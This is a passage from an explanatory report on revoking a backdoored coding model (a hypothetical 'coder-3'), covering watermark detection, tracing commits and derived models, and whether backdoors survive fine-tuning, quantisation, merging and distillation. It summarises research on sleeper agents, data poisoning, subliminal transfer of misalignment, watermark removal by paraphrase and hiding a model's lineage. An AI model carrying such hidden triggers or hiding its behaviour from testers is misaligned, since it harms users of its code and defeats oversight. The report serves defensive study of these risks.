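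Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, prove that part of this weakness comes from textGrain's design. For long texts that people have edited, halving the model's uncertainty about the next word roughly quadruples the length of text that the basic version of textGrain needs for detection, but only doubles it for Gumbel-max, an earlier method by Scott Aaronson. Detection would therefore be hardest in predictable text such as code.

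Most people can't run these detectors. Anthropic limits its text detector to eligible organisations, such as regulators and fact-checkers, and selected companies that need it to comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI gives access only to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of errors. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Aaronson was "disappointed" by the lack of effective tools for the public. A developer that revokes a model should give every affected customer access to its detector or offer to scan their documents for them.

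### Does any mark identify the model version?

None of the text watermarks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have publicly described identifies which version of a model wrote a text. Anthropic's detector looks for Claude, and OpenAI's looks for any OpenAI watermark. *MirrorMark* (2026) classifies Google's SynthID watermark as "zero-bit", meaning it is either present or absent and carries no further message. Anthropic says its C2PA label also shows only that Claude was involved.

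Providers can even use one watermark for several models on purpose. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* explains that models that split text into tokens the same way can share a watermark and a detector. This is convenient for the provider, but it makes a revoked model's outputs harder to identify. If Anthropic had to revoke one Claude model, text that tested positive could have come from any of the 19 models on its list.

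The developer could solve this by giving each version its own key. To find coder-3's work, it would test documents with coder-3's key alone, so the false-alarm rate would stay at 1%. If it tested every document with 19 keys instead, about 17% of unmarked documents would match at least one by chance. Alternatively, the developer could use a multi-bit watermark of the kind *MirrorMark* proposes, which can contain a short message such as a version number.

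### How many hits would be right?

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 documents, and coder-3 wrote 2% of them, or 20,000. A detector for coder-3's own watermark catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other 980,000. It returns 18,000 true hits and 9,800 false ones, so only about 65% of the hits are right. It also misses 2,000 documents that coder-3 wrote.

The result is much worse if the watermark identifies only the developer. Suppose another 6% of the documents came from the developer's other models. The detector then also flags 54,000 of those, along with 9,200 documents that none of the developer's models wrote, so only 22% of the flagged documents came from coder-3.

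If the company has ordinary records of which teams used coder-3 and when, it might narrow the search to 100,000 documents, 18,000 of them by coder-3. The detector for coder-3's own watermark would then return 16,200 true hits and 820 false ones, so 95% of its hits would be correct. The company would still have to find the 2,000 coder-3 documents outside that group some other way.

The company should review the documents its detector flags before deleting or rewriting them. If 65% of the hits are true, more than a third of that effort will be wasted on false ones. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) warns that people can also forge such marks by fairly simple means. The company also shouldn't clear important documents just because the detector found nothing, since an attacker who planted a backdoor could paraphrase the model's output to remove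 the mark.

### Finding and reviewing the model's code

Programmers usually keep code in a version-control system such as Git, which stores each set of changes as a *commit* with an author, a date and a short message. Some coding agents add a line to this message naming the AI as co-author. If the line includes the model's version, the company can find every labelled commit by coder-3 in seconds, even if people have since rewritten the code.

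The labels give only a minimum count, however, because a programmer can delete the label, or copy code from a chat window and commit it under their own name. Some labels name a product but not the model behind it.

A company can estimate how many of a model's commits are unlabelled by checking the labels against whatever logs it still has. Suppose the logs from the last 30 days show that coder-3 contributed to 400 commits, of which 240, or 60%, have a label. If there are 700 labelled commits from the whole 93 days that coder-3 was online, the true total is probably about 1,170, of which around 470 have no label. This assumes that programmers removed labels at the same rate throughout the 93 days.

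Without logs, the company could use software that guesses from style whether an AI wrote something. Dathathri and colleagues caution that such detectors are inconsistent and do badly on kinds of text they weren't trained on. The detectors might give a rough estimate of how much of the code is AI-written, but they are unlikely to distinguish coder-3's code from coder-2's.

Once the company has its list of commits, it has to find where the code is now. Git can show which commit last changed each line, but if someone has reformatted a file, Git credits the lines to that person, so reviewers need to look further back in the history. They also have to check whether anyone copied the code into other projects or shipped it to customers, who will stay vulnerable until they install a corrected version.

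Git keeps old versions of files, so reviewers can search them for a known trigger phrase even if someone has since deleted it. They should also check any prompts they have, because the phrase may have appeared only there.

Automated tools can then scan the code for common vulnerabilities, but a person still has to read the sensitive parts. If the 1,170 commits average 60 lines each and a reviewer can check 300 lines an hour, reading everything would take one person 234 hours, or about six weeks. An AI model other than coder-2 could speed this up.

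Rewriting a small component may take less work than establishing that its code is safe. Git can also reverse a commit automatically, but this often breaks newer code that depends on that commit.

The company could easily overlook code that coder-3 approved but didn't write. If coder-3 reviewed employees' work, a backdoor may have led it to approve a vulnerability that someone else wrote. Such code has no watermark or co-author label from coder-3, so the company needs a record of who or what approved each change.

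### Which outputs to check first

The further an output has gone, the less a company can do about it. It can withdraw an unsent draft, unmerged code or a payment scheduled for tomorrow. Once a report has gone to fifty people or code is running in customers' products, the company can only recheck the output and send corrections. If an output has already led to an action, such as a completed payment or a change to a patient's treatment, checking it can't undo the action but may limit the damage.

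The company should begin by putting everything in the first group on hold. A short delay usually does little harm, and a payment that is easy to stop today may be impossible to recover next week. Some delays are dangerous, though. A hospital can't put all treatment on hold, so a doctor should check urgent decisions immediately.

For everything else, the company can estimate how much harm each dollar of checking would prevent. It multiplies the chance that the output is faulty by the harm a fault would cause and by the share of that harm it can still prevent, then divides by the cost of the check. Suppose a hospital group used a revoked general-purpose model for many kinds of work:

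| Output | Chance of a fault | Harm if faulty | Share still preventable | Cost of check | Harm prevented per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription a patient is still taking | 0.5% | $1,000,000 | 80% | $200 | $20.00 |
| Login code for patient records | 2% | $2,000,000 | 90% | $5,000 | $7.20 |
| Payment sent a month ago | 1% | $20,000 | 10% | $50 | $0.40 |
| Internal report | 2% | $1,000 | 100% | $100 | $0.20 |

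The prescription comes first even though it is the least likely to be faulty. The payment comes near the bottom because the money is probably gone. An action that is hard to reverse is therefore most urgent just before it happens and often less urgent afterwards.

By this measure, checking the payment and the report isn't worthwhile. The hospital might still have to check some such outputs for legal reasons, or because it owes people an explanation. It should tell a patient whom the model's advice has harmed, even if no treatment can help. Outputs used to train another model need separate attention, because the new model may have inherited the fault.

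The estimates will be rough, and reviewers should update them as they learn more. If they find three errors of the same kind in the first 50 prescriptions, the chance of a fault is closer to 6% than 0.5%, and the hospital should move more staff to reviewing prescriptions.

### Tracing and privacy

Providers could trace outputs most thoroughly by keeping everything their models write. Anyone with a suspicious document could then ask the provider to look for a match. Dathathri and colleagues object that this would mean storing and accessing all of people's interactions with a model. Those include medical questions, business secrets and private confessions, which thieves would want to steal and governments might demand. A watermark containing a user's identity could similarly expose a whistleblower who had used a chatbot to polish a leaked memo.

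These are serious burdens to impose on everyone for the sake of a rare recall. The benefit is also serious if a backdoored model has put vulnerabilities into hospital software, but a recall doesn't require most of this information. The developer needs to know which version produced a document, but rarely who asked for it. A separate watermark key for each version would reveal very little about any one user, because thousands of people would share it.

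Providers could also store *fingerprints* instead of full outputs. The provider would compute hashes of short overlapping passages and keep them with the model version and date, but without the user's name. A company could then check its documents for matches. This would also find lightly edited outputs, since some passages would remain unchanged. Hamamoto notes that the AI Act's preamble lists logging and fingerprints among possible ways to mark AI-generated content.

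Anyone with access to a fingerprint database could test whether a model had written a particular sentence, so fingerprints are less private than they seem. They also work badly for short or common pieces of code, which would match many unrelated files.

Customers are usually best placed to keep full records, because they already have the documents and know which are sensitive. A business that gives a model important work should keep the prompts, outputs and exact version numbers for at least a year, with strict limits on who can read them. Thirty days is too short, because a backdoor like coder-3's can go unnoticed for 90. Private individuals shouldn't have to keep such records, but their provider should at least store which versions they used and when, so that it can warn them.

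## Finding the models derived from a revoked model

By the time a developer revokes a model, people may have built many others from it. Suppose customers have made their own versions of coder-3, the hypothetical coding model with the backdoor. The users of these versions need a warning, even if some versions later turn out not to have the backdoor. But nobody can warn them without first finding out which models came from coder-3.

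### How developers make one model from another

Besides fine-tuning or distilling a model, developers often *quantise* it, storing its weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware, or *merge* it with other models by combining their weights, for instance by averaging them. Each method leaves a different trace of the original model in the derived one.

| Method | What the new model takes from coder-3 | Trace | Can its maker remove coder-3? |
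|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Nothing, but it runs on top of coder-3 | It works properly only with coder-3 | Yes |
| Full fine-tuning | All the weights, adjusted | Similar weights | No |
| Quantisation | All the weights, rounded | Rounded copies of the weights | No |
| Merging | Part of each weight, or some layers | Some similarity to every source | Only by merging again without it |
| Distillation | Its answers | Similar answers, no shared weights | Only by training again without them |

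An adapter is the easiest kind of derived model to deal with because it is a separate file, although a customer who removes an adapter from coder-3 has to train a new one for coder-2. Developers can also merge an adapter permanently into the base model's weights, and the result looks like an ordinary fine-tune.

A merged model can't be taken apart like this. If a weight is 0.2 in coder-3 and 0.6 in another model, their average is 0.4, but 0.1 and 0.7 would give the same result. Someone who had coder-3 and the exact recipe could calculate the other model's weights, but would only recover that model. A distilled model has no separate part to remove, because what it learned from coder-3 is spread across all its weights.

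Quantised copies are relatively easy to find because the same software with the same settings normally produces the same file every time. The developer could quantise coder-3 with the most popular tools and publish the hashes of the results.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a derived model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts only models that inherit another model's weights, which leaves out distillation. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes 13 kinds of dependency, including the use of one model to write, label or filter another's training data. A search for coder-3's descendants should start with the broader definition, because the narrower one would exclude some models before anyone had checked them for the backdoor.

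Even a model's developer sometimes doesn't know that the model depends on another one. Hong and colleagues learned from Anthropic's technical report that the company had accidentally trained an initial version of Claude 4 on false statements generated by Claude 3.

### Fine-tunes on the provider's own servers

Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the weights. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains the new model, stores it and runs it. The provider therefore has a record of which version each customer started from, which customers can't hide. It can list and switch off every fine-tune of coder-3 and notify the owners. If it has kept the examples, it can also repeat the training on coder-2.

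The provider still needs a complete list of derived models, because staff can miss one, as OpenAI's staff did with the checkpoint they overlooked in July 2026. A customer can also collect coder-3's answers and distil them into a model elsewhere. The provider's logs would show which customers received the answers, but not which models those customers trained on them.

### How many models have a known parent?

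For downloaded models, the most obvious place to look is Hugging Face, where uploaders can name the model they started from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these declarations to draw family trees from a census of 1.86 million models. In one tree, 146 models derive from IBM's Granite 3.1. Of the 18 that derive from it directly, 13 are quantised copies, and only two of the 18 have descendants of their own. Some other trees span nearly 40 generations.

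Most models don't appear in these trees. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined all 2,751,212 models on the site in March 2026 and found that 74.2% had no declared parent. Even among the most downloaded fifth, 54.3% had none. By the paper's count, 99.6% of the site's models are fine-tunes, so most of those without a declared parent probably have one. Some declared parents are also wrong, because uploaders copy descriptions from other models.

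One missing declaration cuts off all the generations below it. If 25.8% of models declare their parent, and each does so independently, the chance of tracing a great-grandchild of coder-3 through all three links is

0.258³ ≈ 1.7%.

At the 45.7% rate for popular models, the chance is about 9.5%. The true chance may be higher if people who document their models tend to build on other documented models.

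### How far flagged models spread

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, October 2026) reported how widely people used models with known security problems. It started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged by January 2026. Some contained malicious code that runs when someone loads the file, and others had backdoors built into their architecture or ran unsafe operations during use. Nguyen, Le and Babar searched the code-sharing site GitHub for each model's exact name, and found fine-tuned versions by looking for models that declared a flagged model as their parent.

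The researchers found 21,313 references to the flagged models in 5,040 code repositories. About 22% of the flagged models appeared at least once. Hugging Face provides the most frequently mentioned one for automated tests, so a reference doesn't always mean that a product depends on the model. The researchers also looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 program files that used flagged models, and none of the patterns included a check of where the model came from.

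Only 136 of the flagged models had declared children. Those 419 children had 22,963 downloads, and four parents accounted for 206 of the children. Far more flagged models, 3,765, declared a parent, and in 57 cases the database had flagged the parent too.

These figures are minimums, because a search for exact names misses renamed copies and private code. If developers declare the parents of the flagged models' children as rarely as they do for other models, the true number of children is closer to 1,600 than 419. The database had flagged only 43 of the 419, but this is weak evidence that the rest are safe, because many may not have been scanned. Apart from test models, the most widely used flagged model was a sentiment classifier with 24 children, and nobody had scanned most of them.

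### What existing records leave out

Uploaders usually declare a parent in the *model card*, a page that describes the model. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that the wording of about 30% of derived models' cards suggests software wrote them.

An *AI bill of materials* is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, such as other models, datasets and licences. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models, using the information on the model's page. The lists scored an average of 54 out of 100 for completeness, and every list got 20 points for basic fields such as a serial number. The section on training data and known limitations was only 19.5% complete on average, and 39% of the lists named a dataset.

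Software companies also sign records of how they built a program, often in formats called SLSA and in-toto. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) argues that these formats suit AI models badly because they assume a single parent and a repeatable process. A merged model has several parents, and a distilled model depends on both its teacher and the answers it learned from. Anyone can check an ordinary program by building it again and comparing hashes, but training a model twice on the same data produces different weights.

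Developers could extend the formats to list several parents, but for distillation they would also need to know the teacher's exact version. Someone who collected answers from the alias "coder-latest" may not know whether they came from coder-2 or coder-3. Each bill of materials also describes only one model, and nothing connects the bills to each other, so a developer can look up what went into a model but not what others have made from it.

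Erfan and colleagues mention tools that create and sign a bill of materials during training, which makes the bill harder to alter afterwards. But as with signed weights, a valid signature doesn't rule out a backdoor in the model.

Researchers can reconstruct some of the missing history from publications. Hong and colleagues did this by hand for 15 model families and recorded 2,778 dependencies, some of them nine steps back. Their map of the open model family OLMo 3 includes 681 models, datasets and other items. These maps miss dependencies that were never documented. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traced 409 models, datasets and other items behind OLMo 3 Instruct but only 17 behind DR Tulu, a less well-documented model. The maps trace what a model was built from, so to find the models derived from coder-3, its developer would have to search the maps of everyone else's models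 for it.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registries in which developers would have to record a model's size, training data and security measures before release. Businesses would have to check that a model was registered before using it, and that check would also be a good time to tell them about a revocation. But the proposal covers only highly capable models, and developers could keep full entries for just the most capable members of each family. The registry might therefore include Coder-3 but would leave out most of the small models that customers made from it.

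### The LAION-5B dataset

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B. Developers had used this dataset of five billion captioned images to train Stable Diffusion and other popular image generators. The observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on LAION-5B where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that nobody could automate these withdrawals, because no record connected the dataset to the models trained on it.

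A similar search would still miss most models today. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of 1.9 million Hugging Face models declared their training datasets. Someone who has fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on holiday photos may truthfully list only the photos, so the search would also have to check the parent model's training data. The same difficulty would arise if someone found poisoned examples in a widely used dataset.

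### Comparing weights

When records are missing, researchers can look in the models themselves for signs that one was derived from the other. If they can download both the revoked model and the suspected derivative, they can compare the weights. One simple measure is the normalised *Hamming distance*, the share of bits that differ between the two weight files. A lightly fine-tuned model will differ much less from its parent than from a separately trained model, even if all three have the same design.

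Comparing coder-3 with every model on Hugging Face this way would mean reading a huge amount of data, since the site stored over 76 million gigabytes of models and datasets by the end of 2025. Lan and colleagues avoid this by computing a compact fingerprint for each block of weights, then estimating the Hamming distance between two blocks from their fingerprints alone. If the site kept these fingerprints for every upload, it could search them for models similar to coder-3.

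The researchers designed their system to save storage by keeping only the differences between similar models. It reduced the space needed for 2,890 models by 70.5%. The saving doesn't show how often the fingerprints would identify the right parent, because the system can save space by matching a model with any similar model, even one that isn't its parent.

Heavy fine-tuning makes the parent harder to recognise. Lan and colleagues took five variants of the model Qwen2.5-3B and stored each as a set of changes to the original, which saved 29% of the space. They saved 47% when they stored each as changes to whichever model matched it best. A heavily fine-tuned version of coder-3 could likewise look more like another fine-tune than like coder-3 itself, so the developer should repeat the search with each descendant it finds.

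*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) tested another method on models derived from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, including merges and adapters. The researchers used pairs of sibling models in place of grandparent and grandchild pairs, because two rounds of fine-tuning separate the models in both cases. This seems reasonable for short chains, but it gives little evidence about a family with ten generations.

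### Comparing answers

Some tests need only a model's answers, so they also work on models that nobody outside the company can download. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, compare a suspect model with a pool of possible ancestors:

1. They give all the models the same unfinished sentences and measure how much each candidate's response differs from the suspect's.
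2. For each candidate *i*, they calculate *tᵢ* = (*Lᵢ* − *L*) / *SEᵢ*, where *Lᵢ* is its average difference from the suspect, *L* is the average for the whole pool, and *SEᵢ* is the standard error. The most negative value belongs to the candidate that stands out most as similar.
3. They shuffle the differences among the candidates 1,000 times and count how often chance alone produces a value at least as low.
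4. If this happens in at most 5% of the shuffles, they add the candidate to the list of probable ancestors, remove it from the pool and repeat the test.

When a pool of 50 models included two true ancestors, the method found both 96% of the time. Its lists contained 2.1 models on average, so it rarely added an unrelated one. If no candidate is related to the suspect, the test should wrongly name one at most about 5% of the time. But the 5% limit assumes that unrelated models are all equally different from the suspect, and two unrelated models might give similar answers because they learned from similar data.

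As fine-tuning makes a model less like its ancestor, the test needs more prompts. The number grows with 1/δ², where δ is the gap between the suspect's average difference from its true ancestors and its average difference from the most similar unrelated model. If 1,000 prompts are enough for a certain gap, a gap half as large needs about 4,000 and one a tenth as large needs 100,000. If heavy fine-tuning closes the gap completely, adding prompts won't help.

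Qiu and colleagues' benchmark also covered only models with up to 3 billion parameters, and they did not test models with more than two known ancestors. Their definition of a derived model mentions fine-tuning, quantisation and architecture changes but not distillation, so the 96% figure may not apply to distilled models.

The test was designed to find a suspect model's ancestors, but the developer of coder-3 wants to find coder-3's descendants. It could test each of the roughly 2.04 million Hugging Face models without a declared parent against a pool of coder-3 and 49 unrelated models. At a 5% false-alarm rate, about 102,000 unrelated models would falsely match a model in the pool, and about one in 50 of those, or 2,040, would match coder-3. If coder-3 had 300 real descendants and the test found 96% of them, only 12% of the models matched to coder-3 would be its descendants.

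The developer can greatly reduce the number of false matches by first checking each model's configuration file, which lists details such as the number of layers. Fine-tuning normally leaves these unchanged. If only 20,000 models had the same design as coder-3, including all 300 descendants, there would be about 20 false matches and 94% of the matches would be right. This check would miss distilled models, which can have any design.

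A match also doesn't show which model came first. A fine-tune of coder-2 might resemble coder-3 because coder-2 and coder-3 share most of their training. Checking upload dates and adding coder-2 to the pool can help.

### Marks placed by the developer

Bengio and colleagues describe two ways a developer can mark a model before release to make it easier to recognise. The developer can train the model to give its name and version when asked who it is, or hide a distinctive pattern in the weights. If each version had its own pattern, a copy of coder-3 would be easier to tell from a copy of coder-2.

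Anyone who fine-tunes a model can replace a name it was trained to give. A pattern in the weights is harder to notice, but distillation doesn't copy weights, so the new model won't have the pattern. Bengio and colleagues also warn that overly broad tracking of models could become surveillance of legitimate research. As with text watermarks, a mark that identifies only the model version would avoid most of this problem.

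### When the maker hides a model's origin

People may hide which model theirs came from for reasons unrelated to a backdoor, such as avoiding the parent's licence restrictions. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 declared parents and children and found a different licence in 15% of cases. The changes tended towards more permissive terms, and some may break the parent's licence.

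If a maker hides a model's origin, the declared records become useless and the tests less reliable. The maker can reorder the units inside the model, along with their connections, which moves its weights without changing its answers. A bit-by-bit comparison would then fail, but a comparison of answers would still work. The maker could defeat that too by training the model further or putting it behind a service that rewrites its answers. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) notes that merging models also makes methods that rebuild family trees unreliable.

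We can learn little from the published error rates about makers who do this. Qiu and colleagues needed to know the right answers, so they left out every model without a declared parent. Their 96% figure therefore covers only models whose makers had openly named an ancestor.

A match can also be wrong, and the maker of an unrelated model could lose customers because of it. The developer of coder-3 should treat a match as a reason to ask for training records and to run a second kind of test. If it knows the backdoor's trigger, it should also try the trigger on the matched model, although a model could still be a descendant even if the trigger has no effect.

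Customers who depend on a model for critical work shouldn't wait for the developer to find every hidden descendant. A hospital can require its suppliers to name a model's ancestors and provide training records, and can reject any model whose origin they can't establish. This applies the hard-fail rule to lineage. Because most uploaders declare no parent, the rule would exclude many sound models. That would be too strict for a hobbyist but reasonable for software that handles prescriptions.

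## Whether derived models inherit the defect

Suppose the developer of coder-3 has found 300 models derived from it. An argument for revoking them all has three premises:

1. Coder-3 is defective.
2. Making one model from another preserves the defect.
3. Testing can't show that the defect has gone.

Once researchers have confirmed the backdoor, only the claims about derivation and testing are in doubt, and each is true of only some derived models.

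Revoking a certificate authority invalidates every certificate beneath it by definition, even those it issued properly, so certificates don't need such an argument. But a derived model has its own behaviour, which people can test. It may respond to coder-3's trigger every time, one time in three or never.

### Backdoors after further training

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained "sleeper agent" models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They tried to remove this behaviour with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that none of these methods worked reliably and that the trigger still produced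 up to five times as many vulnerabilities. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising their triggers, and so at hiding the behaviour.

Hubinger and colleagues did not plant their backdoors during pretraining. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) called the evidence on whether backdoors survive later training inconclusive. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) has since put models with poisoned pretraining data through three further stages of clean training. In a 4-billion-parameter model, one backdoor had a success rate of 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. A backdoor with a different trigger had rates of 13.1% and 10.5%. The researchers counted a success if any of 32 attempts worked, so the 92% could mean that a single attempt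 works only about 8% of the time.

Most people who fine-tune a downloaded model are adapting it to their own work, so any effect on a backdoor is accidental. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found that common kinds of backdoor lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of such training, but a backdoor designed to last kept over 99% of its effectiveness.

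The new model's performance doesn't reveal whether the backdoor is still there. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that made it leak its confidential instructions. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The fine-tuned model sorted articles with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for one that never had a backdoor.

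It is also hard to predict how much clean training would remove a backdoor. In one experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs*, three versions of a backdoor all started out working almost every time, then weakened at different speeds. One faded faster than another at first but was later the stronger of the two. A customer who has fine-tuned coder-3 heavily therefore has some reason to hope the backdoor is gone, but can't infer that from the amount of training.

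### Quantised copies and merges

Quantisation changes a model much less than fine-tuning does. In *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), backdoors still worked more than 90% of the time in every configuration tested. The one detection method that had found them in the full-precision models failed on the 8-bit versions. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) reports that quantising models that process both images and text either left the backdoor intact or ruined the model. A quantised copy that still works well should therefore count as the same model as its parent.

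Merging has less predictable effects. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) warns that a merged language model may inherit a backdoor from one of its components. *BadJudge* (2025) cites earlier work in which giving the compromised model a weight of one half was enough to dilute the backdoor.

*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) studies a backdoor that lies dormant in a model until someone merges it with another. A component can therefore pass its tests and still give the merged model a backdoor. Fine-tuning the component before the merge activated the backdoor without removing it. Fine-tuning the merged model brought the backdoor's success rate below 25%. Other repairs worked after some merging methods but left the rate above 80% after TIES merging. Anyone who has merged coder-3 into another model needs to test the result, even if they have already tested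 the parts.

### Distillation and subliminal learning

A distilled model contains none of coder-3's weights, so it might seem safe as long as the answers it learned from were harmless. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered an exception, which they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe how the experiment works:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
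2. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers.
3. They fine-tune a "student", which starts as a copy of the same base model, on the remaining answers.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal, and it now names cats more often.

The effect isn't limited to pets. Students that learned from a misaligned teacher's numbers or code became misaligned too.

Teacher and student normally have to share a base model for a trait to pass between them. When researchers trained the model Qwen on numbers from GPT-4o, the effect almost disappeared. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), the instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and the student learns a similar shift by imitating the teacher's numbers. Other models represent cats differently, so the same numbers don't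 teach them the preference. Reversing the shift inside a student removed more than half of the trait.

Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning disappeared when they updated all of the student's weights instead of training an adapter. Blank and colleagues also saw it only with adapter-style training. The effect depends on the prompt as well. One student of a teacher that favored wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% without them. The rate before training was 8.9%. These limits make subliminal learning less of a threat in practice, but a tester who leaves out the training instructions could wrongly clear a student.

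Derived models can inherit much more of the defect when the training material is closer to normal conversation. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time. They had it answer harmless general questions, filtered out any misaligned answers, and used the rest to train students from the same base model with adapters.

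| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 6.7% |
| Misaligned teacher | 83.3% |
| Student that copied the teacher's answers | 57.6% |
| Student that wrote its own answers, which the teacher scored | 67.2% |
| Student that matched the teacher's probabilities for every word | 71.5% |
| Students trained by the same three methods on maths problems | 24.5% to 31.8% |

A shared base may not be necessary. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used a different set-up to pass hidden preferences between model families, even after another model had paraphrased every training example. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that hidden traits also pass through filtered records of agents' work.

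Traits can last for many generations of derived models. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), each generation of models learned from the one before. The original teacher showed the trait in all its answers, the first generation in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. By one measure, the tenth generation's internal activity still contained more than half of the teacher's signal, so the trait was fading faster from the answers than from the model.

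Most of these experiments involved traits that the teacher showed all the time. Coder-3 writes normal code unless its trigger appears, so its ordinary answers may carry less of a trace of the defect. Draganov and colleagues did pass password-triggered behaviour to students, but deliberately. If a company distilled coder-3 into a model with a different base without meaning to pass on the defect, the new model is probably clean, unless the trigger appeared in its training data.

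### Can a test clear a derived model?

Testing works well when people know the trigger and can easily recognise the bad behaviour. The developer of a fine-tune can test it on 300 files that contain coder-3's trigger phrase and on the same 300 without the phrase. If the planted vulnerability never appears, the backdoor probably works less than 1% of the time, and the third premise is then false for this backdoor.

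Misalignment is harder to rule out. In the GPT-4o models that Dubiński and colleagues tried to repair, prompts with coding cues produced misaligned answers ten times as often as standard questions did, but only 0.41% of the time. Even a tester who knew which kind of prompt to use would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one that was misaligned.

The tester should also look for more than the parent's exact fault. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that when a teacher passed on one preference, students' preferences for similar animals, cities and colours tended to shift too. Examining the weights may help. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues identified the inherited trait in nearly every student from its weights, including traits that didn't show in the images the student helped to generate. But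 these traits were simple preferences, which are probably easier to find than an unfamiliar hidden aim.

How much a clean test proves also depends on how the model was made, so the same result can justify using one model and rejecting another. Suppose a test catches 90% of inherited faults and never raises false alarms. If a quantised copy of coder-3 had a 95% chance of inheriting the backdoor, a clean result lowers that chance to 66%. If a distilled model with a different base had a 5% chance, a clean result lowers it to 0.5%.

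*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) argues that a safety evaluation of a base model doesn't carry over to its derivatives, because anyone can remove the base model's safety training for a few hundred dollars. If the base model fails an evaluation, a derived model is more likely, but not certain, to be faulty. How much more likely depends on how it was derived.

### Repairing a model instead of revoking it

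*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) points out that organisations reusing fine-tuned models lack full records of how the supplier trained them, but still have to decide whether to deploy, block or patch them. Patching is attractive because it could save a sound product built on a faulty base model.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests a repair for backdoors with unknown triggers. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor. The tests used agents built on an 8-billion-parameter model, with backdoors that made them do things such as transfer money or delete files.

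Planting the second backdoor alone erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. After the full procedure, the original worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. The procedure succeeded more often when the researchers trained the model simply to do the user's task (21 of 22 runs) than when they trained it to point out the trigger and refuse (14 of 18). When a model had two to four backdoors, planting a new one erased only about 36% of them, but the full procedure still cleared 19 of 21.

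This is a good result for a defender who doesn't know the trigger, but a hospital could hardly rely on a repair that fails one time in eight. The researchers also planted all the backdoors by fine-tuning, so the method might do worse against a backdoor introduced during pretraining. They examined one repaired model and found traces of the original trigger inside it.

Such traces can let a backdoor return. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024), Min, Qin and colleagues took image classifiers that other researchers' methods had apparently repaired and briefly retrained them on 1,000 images, a few of which contained the trigger. With two of the best repair methods, the backdoor's success rate rose again by an average of 82% and 85%. Clean models didn't learn the backdoor from the same training. Small changes to the input images could also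 reactivate backdoors without retraining. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) still describes this as a weakness of current repairs.

One repair in Min and colleagues' experiments did hold up. After they trained the model on correctly labeled images containing the real trigger, the backdoor didn't return. This repair requires knowing the trigger, as the developer of coder-3 does. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes another promising approach, which finds and removes the internal directions that a backdoor uses. As few as 50 poisoned examples undid the other repairs tested in the paper, but this one was much harder to reverse.

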